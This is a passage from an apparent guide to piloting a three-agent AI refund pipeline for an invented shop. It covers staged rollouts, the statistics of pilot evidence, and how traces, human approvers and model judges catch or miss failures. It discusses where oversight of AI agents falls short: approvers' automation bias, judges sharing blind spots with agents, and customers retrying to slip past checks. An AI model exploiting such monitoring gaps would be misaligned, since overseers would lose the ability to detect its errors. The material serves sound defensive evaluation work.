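The order of the early steps is partly a matter of convenience. A shadow run is arguably safer for customers than proposed actions, because employees can't be misled by proposals they never see. Starting with proposed actions is still useful, since an employee can spot obvious nonsense in a few dozen requests before the shop pays to run thousands.

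GitHub uses some of these words differently. Its "staged" mode previews what an automated workflow would do, while its "shadow evaluation" makes real changes to a disposable copy of the live system. GitHub recommends previews when the main worry is bad decisions. The disposable copy is for testing whether changes work properly, for example when several happen at once or the software must avoid duplicates. Before its first real payment, the shop could similarly connect the pipeline to a test version of the payment service.

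### What a shadow run cannot reveal

During a shadow run, the payment agent's requests go to a recorder instead of the payment service. The recorder returns an invented confirmation, because without a reply the agent would report an error and perhaps try again. The run therefore contains a mock tool even though the emails are real. The recorder will not reproduce the late reply that led to a double refund unless a developer programs it to.

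A more basic limitation is that the shop sees only the results of its staff's decisions. Suppose it runs the pipeline in shadow on all 50,000 requests for a month, and the pipeline agrees with the staff on 47,000. For those, what happened to the customers is a reasonable guide to what would have happened under the pipeline, apart from differences in timing and wording. For the other 3,000, the shop can't see what the pipeline's decisions would have led to.

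Suppose 1,000 of those 3,000 are customers whom the staff paid and the pipeline would have refused. Some might have accepted the refusal, some might have sent a better photograph, and a few might have asked their bank to reverse the original payment. We can't tell from the recording how many would have done each, yet these are the requests where the choice between the pipeline and the staff matters. An independent reviewer can judge which decision fitted the policy, but not how the customer would have reacted.

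Customers also learn from the answers they get. If the pipeline approved every email containing "cracked on arrival", some customers would eventually notice and tell others, much as Anthropic's staff discovered they could talk the office shopkeeper into discounts. A shadow run could last a year without revealing this, because customers never receive the pipeline's answers.

For a fairer comparison with staff, the pipeline should read the order as it stood when the email arrived, as in a replay. The shop should also save the pipeline's decision when it is made, as GitHub advises, rather than reconstruct it later from logs. GitHub also recommends recording who made each later correction, because not every change is evidence of an error. An employee may reduce a £40 refund to £20 because the pipeline was wrong, or because the customer offered to keep the kettle at a discount.

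### From approved refunds to a canary release

The shop's limits can change as the pipeline moves from one stage to the next. These figures are invented, and the last column is the daily number of refunds multiplied by the largest refund.

| Step | Requests a month | Largest refund | Refunds a day | Hold before payment | Most it can pay in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions after approval | 500 | £50 | 25 | Until an employee approves | £1,250 |
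| Canary release | 2,500 | £50 | 100 | 24 hours | £5,000 |
| Wider autonomous use | 45,000 | £100 | 1,500 | 24 hours above £50 | £150,000 |

The caps protect the shop much less in the final stage. If the pipeline normally paid 1,200 refunds a day averaging £40, or £48,000 in total, the shop could add a daily limit of £60,000. This would stop a run of unusually large refunds sooner than the cap on the number of refunds would. If each refund were £100, for example, the limit would stop them after 600 refunds rather than 1,500. It would not stop a small but steady number of wrong refunds.

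The canary release in the table covers 5% of requests. AWS recommends starting a new version at 5–10% of traffic, which for this shop would be 2,500 to 5,000 requests a month. AWS offers no evidence for that range, and its advice is about new versions of agents already in service. The right share depends on how much harm the agents could do while handling those requests. For a large bank, 5% of payments could be far too many.

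The shop should switch all three agents in the pipeline to the new version together. If it sends 5% of requests to a new intake agent but keeps the old decision agent, it will be testing a combination it may never have tried. It should also assign each customer, rather than each email, to either the pipeline or staff. Otherwise, if a customer writes twice about one lamp, the pipeline and an employee could both work on her order at the same time.

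A small canary release is poor at revealing faults that arise when overlapping requests affect each other. The number of pairs of requests in progress at the same time grows roughly with the square of the volume, so at 5% of the volume there are only 0.25% as many overlapping pairs (0.05 × 0.05). Such a fault that would occur 40 times a month in full use would occur about once in ten months in the canary release.

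The shop can recreate some of that pressure without including more customers. The canary release receives about 3.5 requests an hour. If the shop holds these and starts them together once an hour, three or four will be in progress at once, as in full use. Customers will wait up to an hour longer, which should be acceptable for a refund. According to Pan and colleagues, some teams already process requests in hourly or overnight batches.

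### How far organisations go up the ladder

Many organisations seem content to keep people involved. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 16 used a structured workflow rather than letting the agent plan freely. One agent investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers, without permission to change the live system. It can be sensible for such a team to stay at the first stage.

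The paper also states that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. The evidence for "primarily" is weak, because respondents could choose several methods and only 31 answered. The survey shows that 74% used human evaluation and 52% used a language model as a judge. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review results. Two of these teams sent responses with low confidence scores to experts and checked a random sample of those with high scores. The shop could use this method when it no longer requires approval for every refund, since the random sample would expose mistakes in responses to which the judging model gave high confidence scores.

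These findings describe common practice in 2025 but are not evidence that it works. The participants volunteered, many came from the researchers' professional networks, and the models they used are well out of date. More importantly, the analysis covers only agents that reached a pilot or production, and agents that failed earlier may have had just as many approval steps.

Singapore's IMDA is similarly cautious in its guidance. It suggests widening access gradually, starting with experienced users, more secure tools or lower-risk internal systems. It also describes four levels of human involvement, from most to least. At the first, a person directs and approves every step. At the second, a person must approve significant steps, and at the third, approval is required only at critical steps or failures. At the fourth, people observe and may audit the results later.

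A canary release with a £50 limit on refunds seems consistent with IMDA's framework, which gives a payment "above a predefined amount" as an example of a critical step. The shop would still have to justify the £50 limit. IMDA also lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, and requiring approval for every refund would keep the pipeline at the approval stage indefinitely.

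The May 2026 update added advice on multi-agent systems and more than ten case studies. One describes how GovTech, the agency that builds digital services for Singapore's government, introduced coding assistants in phases, according to Rajah & Tann Asia, whose head of technology law contributed to the update. At first, only GovTech employees could use the assistants, only on low-risk systems, and without external tools. The agency used this period to set up central logging and monitoring, test its guardrails against attacks, and make approval requests less tiring to read.

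The case illustrates well how to use a restricted first phase, although the law firm's account gives no failure rates and coding assistants differ from a pipeline that pays customers. GovTech has since taken a similar approach on a larger scale. GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* (2026) reports that GovTech is piloting a set of agent tools with some public officers before a broader rollout later in 2026. It is also building a registry of who owns each agent, as Singapore prepares to offer agents to around 150,000 officers.

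### When close oversight hides failures

The extra oversight in a pilot may prevent the failures that the organisation needs to find. Suppose a shop's pipeline proposes a wrong refund in 2% of requests, and the employee who approves refunds catches 80% of these errors. In 500 requests, the pipeline makes 10 errors and the employee catches 8, so only 0.4% of requests lead to a wrong payment. If the shop removes the approval step because that figure looks good, the rate will rise to 2%.

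The shop can avoid this mistake by judging the pipeline on the refunds it proposed rather than the refunds it paid. It would need to record every correction, including informal ones. An employee who fixes an order number before clicking "approve" without recording the change improves the refund but removes the evidence of the pipeline's error. A second person should also check a sample of the approved refunds, because the two errors that the approver missed will otherwise be counted as successes.

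Approvers may also become less careful. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much, especially after it has performed well. Baker McKenzie notes that the May update suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. Neither measure is conclusive, because a falling override rate can mean that the agents have improved or that the approver has stopped reading, and a fast response may only mean that the request was easy. Occasionally giving the approver a deliberately wrong proposal, with the payment blocked, would help show whether they are still checking.

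Better records do not fully answer the objection, because an approver also changes how the agents work together. When every refund waits for a person, the payment agent handles requests one at a time and has little chance to repeat a payment within seconds. The delay causes other faults, such as payments based on orders that have since changed. The system therefore behaves differently without the approver, and the shop can learn how only by running it that way. This is the main reason for a canary release. To see what difference the approver makes, the shop could also remove approval for a random half of the eligible requests and compare the two halves.

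### Customers who never agreed to a pilot

A pilot also exposes people to mistakes for the sake of a test that most of them will not know about. Launching without a pilot would expose all 50,000 requests to the same mistakes, which is a good reason not to launch at once, but the shop could also leave the work with its staff. Customers in the pilot bear some of the risk, while much of the benefit goes to the shop.

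Asking customers for consent would be the most respectful approach, but those who agree may differ from those who don't, which would make the sample unrepresentative. Reading a consent form may also be too much to ask of someone who wants a £40 refund for a broken kettle. A sentence in the terms and conditions would solve the practical problem, but it wouldn't give customers a real choice because few would read it.

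A reasonable compromise is to tell customers that AI agents are helping with their request and offer a simple way to reach a person instead. IMDA recommends disclosing the use of agents from the start, explaining what they can do and how they use personal data, and giving people someone to contact if they disagree with a decision. It also calls for explicit consent to data use "where necessary". The shop should record how many customers choose a person, since a large number would make its sample less representative.

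The design of the pilot matters more than the notice. If only employees can refuse a refund, the shop, rather than the customer, will lose money from most of the pipeline's mistaken decisions. Customers still face delays, and their details could reach someone else. Neither notice nor consent covers people who are only mentioned in an email, such as the neighbour who accepted the toaster.

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets rules for testing AI in real-world conditions for the high-risk uses listed in one of the Act's annexes, including hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Ordinary retail refunds are not on the list, so the shop's pilot would not need approval under that article. It might need approval if the shop added an agent that judged whether customers were creditworthy.

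A company testing a job-applicant screening pipeline on real people would face much heavier duties. Outside the Act's supervised test programmes, it would need an approved test plan and, in general, the informed consent of the people involved. The test could last six months and be extended once for another six, and the company would have to be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The rules may have changed since 2024, so anyone planning such a test should check the current text.

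Even if the shop's pilot falls outside Article 60, data-protection law still applies, and the AI Act's separate duty to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system can apply too. Customers also keep any right to a refund under consumer law, even if the pipeline rejects their request.

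## How many cases a pilot needs and how long its results hold

One condition in the invented shop's stage gate is that the pipeline has paid no customer twice. Basic probability shows how many requests the pipeline must handle before that record is good evidence that double payments are rare.

### The chance of seeing a failure at all

Suppose a failure affects a proportion *p* of requests, and requests fail independently of one another. All *n* requests in a pilot avoid the failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the failure appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the failure has a 26% chance of appearing in a pilot of 300 requests and a 92% chance in a pilot of 2,500.

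| How often the failure happens | Failures a month in full use | Chance of at least one in 300 requests | In 500 | In 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 95% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 500 | 100 | 45% | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 26% | 39% | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 3% | 5% | 22% |

These are the chances that the failure happens, but someone also has to notice it. If the shop's checks catch only half of the wrong refunds, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 looks like 1 in 2,000, and the chance of finding the failure in 2,500 requests drops from 92% to 71%.

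### What a clean record rules out

After the pilot, the shop knows how many failures it saw and wants to estimate the rate, so it has to run the calculation backwards. Suppose it saw none in 300 requests. It can look for the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives 300 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/300, or 1%. More generally, after *n* independent cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

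A clean pilot of 300 requests cannot rule out a failure rate of 1%, which would mean 500 failures a month at 50,000 requests. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 1%, fewer than one in 20 such pilots would come out clean. It does not mean that this pipeline has a 95% chance of a failure rate below 1%, which would also depend on what the shop had reason to believe beforehand.

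Bounding a failure rate at 1% takes exactly 299 clean trials, according to Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, plans a few hundred runs per condition before claiming that agents cause damage less than 1% of the time. Ruling out rarer failures takes proportionally more cases. To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, the shop would need about 3,000 clean requests, which would take six months at 500 a month. For 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000, which would take five years.

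Only requests in which the failure could have happened should count towards *n*. If the pipeline paid 240 of the 300 customers, the bound for double payments is 3/240, or 1.25%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups. If 40 of the emails contained a long forwarded thread and none of those requests failed, up to about 7% of such requests could still fail.

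### When the pilot does find failures

Suppose the pipeline sends two wrong refunds in 300 requests. The observed rate is 0.67%, but a pipeline with a higher true rate could easily have produced only two. The upper bound is about 2.1%, the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of two or fewer failures. At that rate, the pipeline would send more than 1,000 wrong refunds a month. With one failure instead of two, the bound would be about 1.6%.

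These are one-sided bounds, which suit a shop that worries only about the rate being too high. Many online calculators instead give a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For two failures in 300, the upper end of that interval is about 2.4%.

A team that expects a few failures should plan for a larger pilot. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, the shop needs 299 requests with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software trained by reinforcement learning, uses a looser target of a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence. It requires 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two.

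How low the bound needs to be depends on what the shop plans to do next. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument for aircraft. Test flights of a new type may provide enough evidence for six months of service with a small fleet, though not for its whole service life. Evidence from those six months then supports a longer period with more aircraft.

In the same way, 300 clean requests are weak evidence for full use but may be enough for a canary release. A 1% bound allows up to 25 failures among the canary's 2,500 monthly requests, which the shop might be able to find and correct. If those 2,500 requests are also clean, the bound falls to 0.12%, or 60 failures a month at full volume. This works only if the larger release resembles the smaller one, because the bound accounts for chance in which requests arrived but not for differences between test and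 live use, like those that made some of OpenAI's forecasts inaccurate.

### Similar requests count for less

The 300 requests might come from 30 customers who wrote ten times each. If the pipeline misreads one email from a customer who forwards long threads, it will probably misread her others too. Statisticians measure how similar the outcomes are within each customer's requests with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if those outcomes are no more alike than outcomes from different customers, and 1 if each customer's requests either all succeed or all fail.

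If each customer sends *m* requests and the results for the same customer have correlation ρ, *n* requests are worth about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of a total. Ten independent results, each with variance σ², have a total variance of 10σ². Correlation adds ρσ² for each of the 90 ordered pairs of results, which makes the total 10σ²(1 + 9ρ). With ten requests per customer and a ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so the shop's 300 requests are worth about 107 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate after a pilot with no failures is then 2.8%, or 1,400 failures a month instead of 500.

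A clean pilot can't show what ρ is, because it has no failures to compare. The shop could estimate it from its staff's mistakes or the disagreements in a shadow run. As a rough guide, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 among coding-agent sessions from the same software project. At ten requests per customer, correlations in that range would make 300 requests as informative as about 125 to 173 independent ones.

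Repeated runs of one email are far from independent cases. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, has 225 cases, each run 30 times. Counting all 6,750 runs as independent would make the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, about 5.5 times too small. Since 5.5 is roughly the square root of 30, the extra runs of each case added almost no information about other cases. Asking one model to judge the same answer repeatedly has a similar problem. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten such ratings gave only as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones.

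The shop's random sample of 1 request in 125 will contain few repeat customers. The canary release will contain more, because it sends all of a customer's requests to either the pipeline or staff. Requests from the same day can also resemble each other. A slow payment service might affect 40 refunds in one morning, so 300 requests spread over a month are better evidence than 300 from a single week.

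### Looking at the results more than once

Suppose the shop tests whether its pipeline makes more mistakes than its staff, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two are equally good. If it runs the test after each of five equal batches instead of once at the end, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to roughly 14%. Five independent tests would give 23% (1 − 0.95^5), but the chance is lower here because each test includes the requests from the earlier ones.

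Checking the results repeatedly can also make a pilot too easy to pass. The shop might plan to stop at 299 clean requests, see a failure and extend the pilot to 473, then see a second failure and extend it to 628. Each of those sizes is right if the shop fixed it in advance. But a pipeline with a true failure rate of 1% now has three chances to pass, and will do so about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

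The simplest remedy is to choose the number of requests in advance and judge the gate once. If the shop wants to check the results five times, it can test at the 1% level each time, which keeps the overall chance of error to at most 5%. It should still pause the pipeline as soon as it finds a double payment, because a false alarm would only cause some delay, while waiting for the planned date could leave more customers with the wrong refund.

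*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a bound that a developer can check after every case. The rule of three also needs a definition of failure, and some failures will be of a kind that nobody has defined, so the paper estimates the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure that has not appeared before.

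The classic estimate of the chance that the next case will bring something new is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases. If 400 refund requests produce four kinds of failure once each, about 1% of further requests should bring a new kind. That estimate does not allow for repeated checking, so Li and colleagues use a method that works like a series of bets. Before each session, an imaginary gambler bets that it will bring nothing new. As long as the true chance of something new is above a chosen threshold, the odds do not favour the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the original stake. If the gambler reaches that amount, the developer can conclude that the chance of something new has fallen below the threshold.

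Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents and distinguished 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind was below 10%, which is discouraging for anyone with a pilot of 500 requests. However, this number depends on how finely one divides failures into kinds, and a language model wrote the descriptions behind these categories. The method also gives minor failures, such as a misspelt name, the same weight as serious ones, such as an emptied bank account. Li and colleagues leave agents that interact with each other to future work.

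### When the pipeline changes

These calculations assume that every case tests the same version of the pipeline. If the shop runs 300 clean requests, rewrites the decision agent's prompt and runs another 300, it has 300 clean requests for the new version, not 600. A new model or tool also restarts the count. Otherwise a team that repaired one failure every week could claim a long record by combining cases from many versions. Apart from urgent repairs, the shop should avoid changes while it collects evidence for a gate.

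Discarding all the earlier evidence may seem wasteful, so safety researchers have looked for ways to reuse some of it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving. In their example, if assessors are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. The car's software stays the same, so the example does not show how much of the evidence would still count for a new version.

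*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) does consider a new version, and its result is harsher. Even if the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and the assessors are 80% confident that the new one is safer, the new version could need another 69 million miles to support a very demanding safety claim. Both calculations are deliberately pessimistic, using the least favourable beliefs that fit the assessors' assumptions, but they suggest that confidence in an upgrade is a poor substitute for testing it.

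The shop can test more easily than a car company because it can replay old requests to check the new version's decisions and use live cases only to test its payments.

### Failures that more cases will not reveal

So far we have assumed that each request has a fixed chance of failing. Some failures instead depend on how many agents there are or how busy the system is, and a pilot could run for years without showing them.

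A system of *k* agents has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so three agents have 3 pairs and ten have 45. If each request in a ten-agent system involved only two agents, 300 requests spread evenly would test each pair about seven times. A pair that failed on a third of its requests would still have a 6% chance of showing no failures. The shop's fixed chain is easier to test because every approved refund passes through all three agents.

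A canary release can also miss problems that occur only under heavy load. At 1%, it handles 500 requests a month, or fewer than one an hour. Suppose the shop's language model provider limits the number of calls per minute, and the shop's software switches to a cheaper model when it reaches the limit. This would happen on busy afternoons in full use but never in the canary release, however long it lasted, so the shop would learn nothing about the cheaper model's mistakes.

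A clean record can also give little assurance about an agent that keeps trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps. They show that the assurance such tests give depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. In one example, ten attempts at each of four steps have all failed. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record is enough to put the risk of it completing the task below 1% over 169 further attempts, but over only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

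The same arithmetic applies to a dishonest customer of the invented shop. Suppose he must get past two checks, each of which wrongly lets him through once in 1,000 attempts, and he makes 100 attempts in all. If a failure sends him back to the first check, his chance of passing both is about 0.01%. If the pipeline saves a note that he has already passed the first check, his chance is nearly 0.5%.

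Failures like these need their own tests, which the shop can run alongside the pilot.

| What the failure depends on | Example in the shop | Separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | A limit on calls triggers the cheaper model | Run recorded requests at and above the busiest hour's rate, using a test version of the payment service |
| Combinations of agents | Two agents each leave a check to the other | List the pairs that exchange messages or share records, and test each pair with difficult cases |
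| Length of use | Old correspondence fills an agent's context window | Start from a large saved history, and run for weeks |
| Repeated attempts | A customer retries until a check fails | Attack the pipeline many times through one account |
| Rare outside events | The payment service stops for an hour | Cause the interruption deliberately in a test system |

### When the reviewers change

Pilot results can also mislead if the people who judge the agents change during the pilot. *Reliability of AI Agents*, an October 2026 working paper by Zhang and Esposito, shows how large this effect can be. It studies a single agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment company micro1. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches, using a nine-part checklist that included delays, interruptions and sound quality.

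The average score hardly changed over those months, so the agent seemed not to have improved. But one reviewer had scored alone until late May, when a stricter colleague joined and took about half of each batch. Zhang and Esposito treat each score as a sum:

score = state of the agent in that batch + severity of the reviewer + noise

Both main reviewers scored work in nine batches. The agent was the same for both within a batch, so the difference in their average scores was attributed to the reviewers. The newer reviewer's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary). From 9 May to 10 August, the agent improved by 0.48 standard deviations, but the change of reviewers lowered the average by 0.34, so the raw score rose by only 0.13 (figures are rounded). Over the whole period, the score adjusted for reviewer rose by 0.53.

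This adjustment works only if the reviewers received similar interviews and each stayed about as strict throughout. The gap between them varied from 0.53 to 0.90, but the newcomer was stricter in every batch. The first reviewer's scores alone also improved clearly, without adjustment. Support requests about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to those about technical problems, which is some outside evidence of improvement. However, the adjustment cannot distinguish a better agent from easier interviews, and the mix of jobs and applicants did change.

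The newcomer was much harsher on delays but reported critical failures less often, so a single correction for severity would have been wrong for some kinds of failure. After a new version in April, the overall score rose by 0.20 standard deviations even though critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the new version caused the rise in critical failures, because there were only two batches before the change and two after, and a recording fault may explain some of the failures. The rise is still a good reason for the shop to count double payments separately from minor mistakes.

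The shop can avoid the reviewer problem by having two people judge some of the same refunds in every batch, and by never replacing all its reviewers at once. Zhang and Esposito advise treating a new version of an automated judge as a new reviewer.

### How quickly the results age

The interview agent's scores also shifted when micro1's records showed no new version. The largest shift came in late May, seven weeks after the last one. Zhang and Esposito could not tell whether the cause was a change missing from the company's code records, an unannounced update by the model's provider, or different applicants. A team may therefore need to start a new count of cases without knowing it.

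Zhang and Esposito estimated how quickly this unexplained movement makes an old score useless for comparing versions. If the movement adds variance *q* each week, the uncertainty about the agent after *h* weeks has variance *P* + *qh*, where *P* is the variance left after the last batch. The estimated weekly movement had a standard deviation of 0.086, so *q* is about 0.0074. After five weeks, *qh* is about 0.037, and adding *P* brings the total to about 0.04, a standard deviation of 0.20. That is as large as the April version's apparent effect on the overall score, which was the largest effect they saw. Beyond five weeks, the company could no longer tell whether a change of that size had happened.

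The five-week estimate is too uncertain to use as a standard expiry date for test results. Its 95% interval runs from 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches give little information about how quickly the scores change. The estimate also depends heavily on one jump in late May. When Zhang and Esposito allowed for that jump separately, the remaining scores were consistent with no drift between versions. The agent seems to have changed in a few sudden steps, so a result could be out of date after a week or still sound after several months.

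A pipeline of three agents has more parts that can change without notice, but no comparable study shows whether its results go out of date sooner. The invented shop could check for such changes by replaying the same few hundred requests every week. If the results change by more than chance would explain and nobody at the shop has altered anything, the model's provider may well have changed the model. If the replayed results stay the same while live errors increase, the cause is more likely a change in what customers write or in the live systems.

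## Finding unexpected behaviour during the pilot

Counting failures only helps if somebody notices them. In the invented shop, the trace of a wrong refund can look just like the trace of a correct one, and the shop will soon have more traces than people can read. It needs records that make mistakes visible, and a way to choose which records its staff should read.

### What to record

Reid and colleagues list several kinds of data a team can observe, including the agents' actions, the messages between them, the state of their environment and operational figures such as response times. The shop could organise its records into four levels.

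| Level | What the shop records | Example of what it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | Each tool call, with its details, reply and timing | The payment agent gives store credit after a card refund fails |
| Handover | What one agent had read, and what it passed on | The intake agent enters a coat's order number for a complaint about a lamp |
| Whole run | Every step in order, with the version of each agent | Two agents send the same form back and forth |
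| Outside systems afterwards | The payments ledger, order records and sent emails | A customer receives £80 instead of £40 |

A trace needs to identify retries, because otherwise 27 attempts at one refund would look like 27 separate payments. The traces in *MAESTRO* have fields for each attempt's number, what triggered it and which earlier step it repeats. If the shop also attaches one reference number to the email, the trace and the payment, an employee can find the run that produced any entry in the ledger.

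The software that connects agents can drop information. LangGraph, for example, dropped usage figures for some kinds of model call even when the model's provider could supply them. The shop could check for gaps by comparing the calls in its traces with those on its provider's bill.

Some failures leave no trace, as when a restart erased the refund request over the weekend. To find them, the shop has to start from its inbox and check that every email led to a payment, a refusal or an open case.

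### A refund that looks right at every step

Suppose a customer buys a £45 toaster and a £55 blender with a code for 20% off, so she pays £80 instead of £100. The toaster arrives dented and she asks for her money back.

| Step | What the trace shows | Why it looks acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | A form with her name, the order number and "toaster dented" | Every detail matches her email |
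| Decision agent | A price of £45, delivery four days ago and an approval for £45 | The policy allows a full refund on damaged goods |
| Payment agent | One request for £45, which the payment service confirms | The amount is below the £50 limit |
| Order record | A refund for the toaster | It agrees with the payment |

The payments ledger shows £80 coming in and £45 going out. With the discount, she paid £36 for the toaster (£45 × 80/100), so the shop refunded £9 too much. The payment service accepted the refund because £45 is less than the £80 she paid. The decision agent used the list price, which was the only price its tool returned. Someone reading the trace would see only that price too, and would probably agree with the decision.

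A short program can catch the mistake by calculating what each customer paid for the returned item and comparing it with the refund. This check is worth running even if each overpayment is small. If the shop overpaid one in ten of its 40,000 monthly refunds by £9, it would lose £36,000 a month.

The program should check the ledger again a few days later, because a payment can fail after the service has confirmed it. If a customer has closed her bank account, the bank may return the money while the order record still shows a refund.

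The ledger would not expose the coat refund, however, because that customer had paid £90 for the coat and received £90 back. The shop would have to compare his email with the intake agent's form to see that he had complained about a lamp.

### Failures that raise no error

The toaster and coat refunds are both silent failures. *MAESTRO*, published in January 2026, gives some idea of how common these are. It ran 12 example systems, mostly official ones for popular agent frameworks, at least 20 times each, with a limit of ten minutes per run. Its failure analysis covers three of the systems, which used small models from Google and OpenAI to answer questions with known answers.

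About 75% of the failures were silent. Of all failures, 47.6% were answers that left out something necessary, and another 27.7% contained a wrong fact. Crashes and timeouts, which ordinary monitoring software would detect, made up only 8.2%. Most of the rest were empty answers (16.0%). The study counts these as explicit failures, but an empty answer causes an error only if software checks for it. Without that check, about 91% of the failures would have been silent.

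These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often the systems failed. The models are also out of date, and answering questions is different from paying refunds. Practitioners still worry about the problem, which panellists highlighted in a webinar covered by InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026). But the 75% isn't a constant, because it depends on the checks around the agents. Once the shop compares refunds with the ledger, an overpaid toaster refund raises an error and is no longer a silent failure.

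The models also failed in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned nothing when it failed, while GPT-4o-mini tended to give a complete but wrong answer. A team that switched from Gemini to GPT-4o-mini might see fewer errors in its logs even if its pipeline made just as many mistakes.

### Looking for failures nobody listed

The program that checks discounts can only find problems that somebody has already thought of. To find others, the shop's staff have to read some traces chosen at random. At five minutes each, 100 traces take about eight hours, and a problem that affects 1% of requests has a 63% chance of appearing among them. For each trace, they should read the customer's email first and decide what ought to happen before looking at what the agents did, because a fluent explanation can make a poor decision seem reasonable.

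Some problems don't show up in any single trace. Suppose the staff close 2% of requests as "withdrawn" and the pipeline closes 9%. Each case may look fine, since the customer had not replied, but by comparing the two rates the shop would find the cause, which is its own instruction to close requests within a day. The shop can also compare the average refund, the share of refusals and the number of customers who write again. Reid and colleagues also suggest comparing later figures with those from the launch, to detect a gradual decline.

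It also helps to group the runs that differ from the rest and read a few from each group. *MAESTRO* compares repeated runs of the same system in two ways. The Jaccard similarity, which is the number of connections between agents that appear in both runs divided by the number that appear in either, averaged 0.86. A measure of whether the calls came in the same order averaged 0.65. In systems like these, a different order of calls is fairly normal, so an unusual connection is a better reason to read a trace than an unusual order.

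The shop's agents always run in the same order, so the shop would do better to compare runs by the Jaccard similarity of their tool calls. If a normal run opens the account, the order and the policy and then issues a refund, a run that also opens a second customer's account has a similarity of 4/5, or 0.8, to the normal one. This method would miss the coat and toaster refunds, because those runs used exactly the usual tools.

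Staff corrections may reveal such cases. One corrected order number looks like a slip, but ten in a week point to a problem with the intake agent. Complaints also help, but customers who receive too little money are much more likely to complain than those who receive too much. A shop that relied on complaints might conclude that its pipeline was too strict while it was losing money through overpayments.

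### What an automated judge finds and misses

A person would need more than 800 hours to read 10,000 traces at five minutes each, so the shop will probably want a language model to read them first. Suppose 50 of the traces contain a real failure, and the model flags 90% of those and 5% of the good runs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good runs | 498 | 9,452 | 9,950 |
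| Total | 543 | 9,457 | 10,000 |

Only about one flagged trace in 12 contains a real failure, because good runs are much more common than bad ones. The judge still saves the staff a lot of work, since they would find about three failures in 543 traces picked at random, compared with 45 in the 543 it flagged.

The shop doesn't know the judge's detection rate in advance and can't learn it from the flagged traces alone. Suppose there were 150 failures, and the judge caught only 45 because it shared a blind spot with the agents. It would flag about 538 traces (45 plus 5% of 9,850), and the staff would again find 45 failures among them. The results would look almost the same as before, but the judge would have missed 105 failures instead of five.

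Reading some unflagged traces would expose the difference. A random sample of 300 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of the 105 missed failures, but only a 15% chance if there were five. If the staff found three failures in the sample, they could estimate that 1% of the unflagged traces, or about 95, contained one. The judge would then have caught about 45 of 140 failures, or 32%. A sample with no failures would be reassuring but far from conclusive, because by the rule of three there could still be up to about 95 failures among the unflagged traces.

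The number of flags is also a poor guide to how often the pipeline fails. If a proportion *p* of runs fail, the judge flags a proportion

*f* = *dp* + *a*(1 − *p*)

where *d* is its detection rate and *a* its false-alarm rate. Rearranging gives *p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*). With 543 flags in 10,000 traces, *p* is (0.0543 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05), or about 0.5%. But if the judge's false-alarm rate were 4.5% instead of 5%, the same 543 flags would imply a failure rate of 1.1%, more than twice as high.

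The shop therefore needs to measure both rates on traces that people have labelled. Overall accuracy would be misleading, because a judge that never flagged anything would be right 99.5% of the time. A random sample of 300 traces would contain only one or two failures, so the shop should add known failures from complaints, corrections and the ledger. Even if the judge catches 45 of 50 known failures, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 78% to 97%. The judge may also do worse on new kinds of failure than on those people already recognise.

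### An alarm at each step

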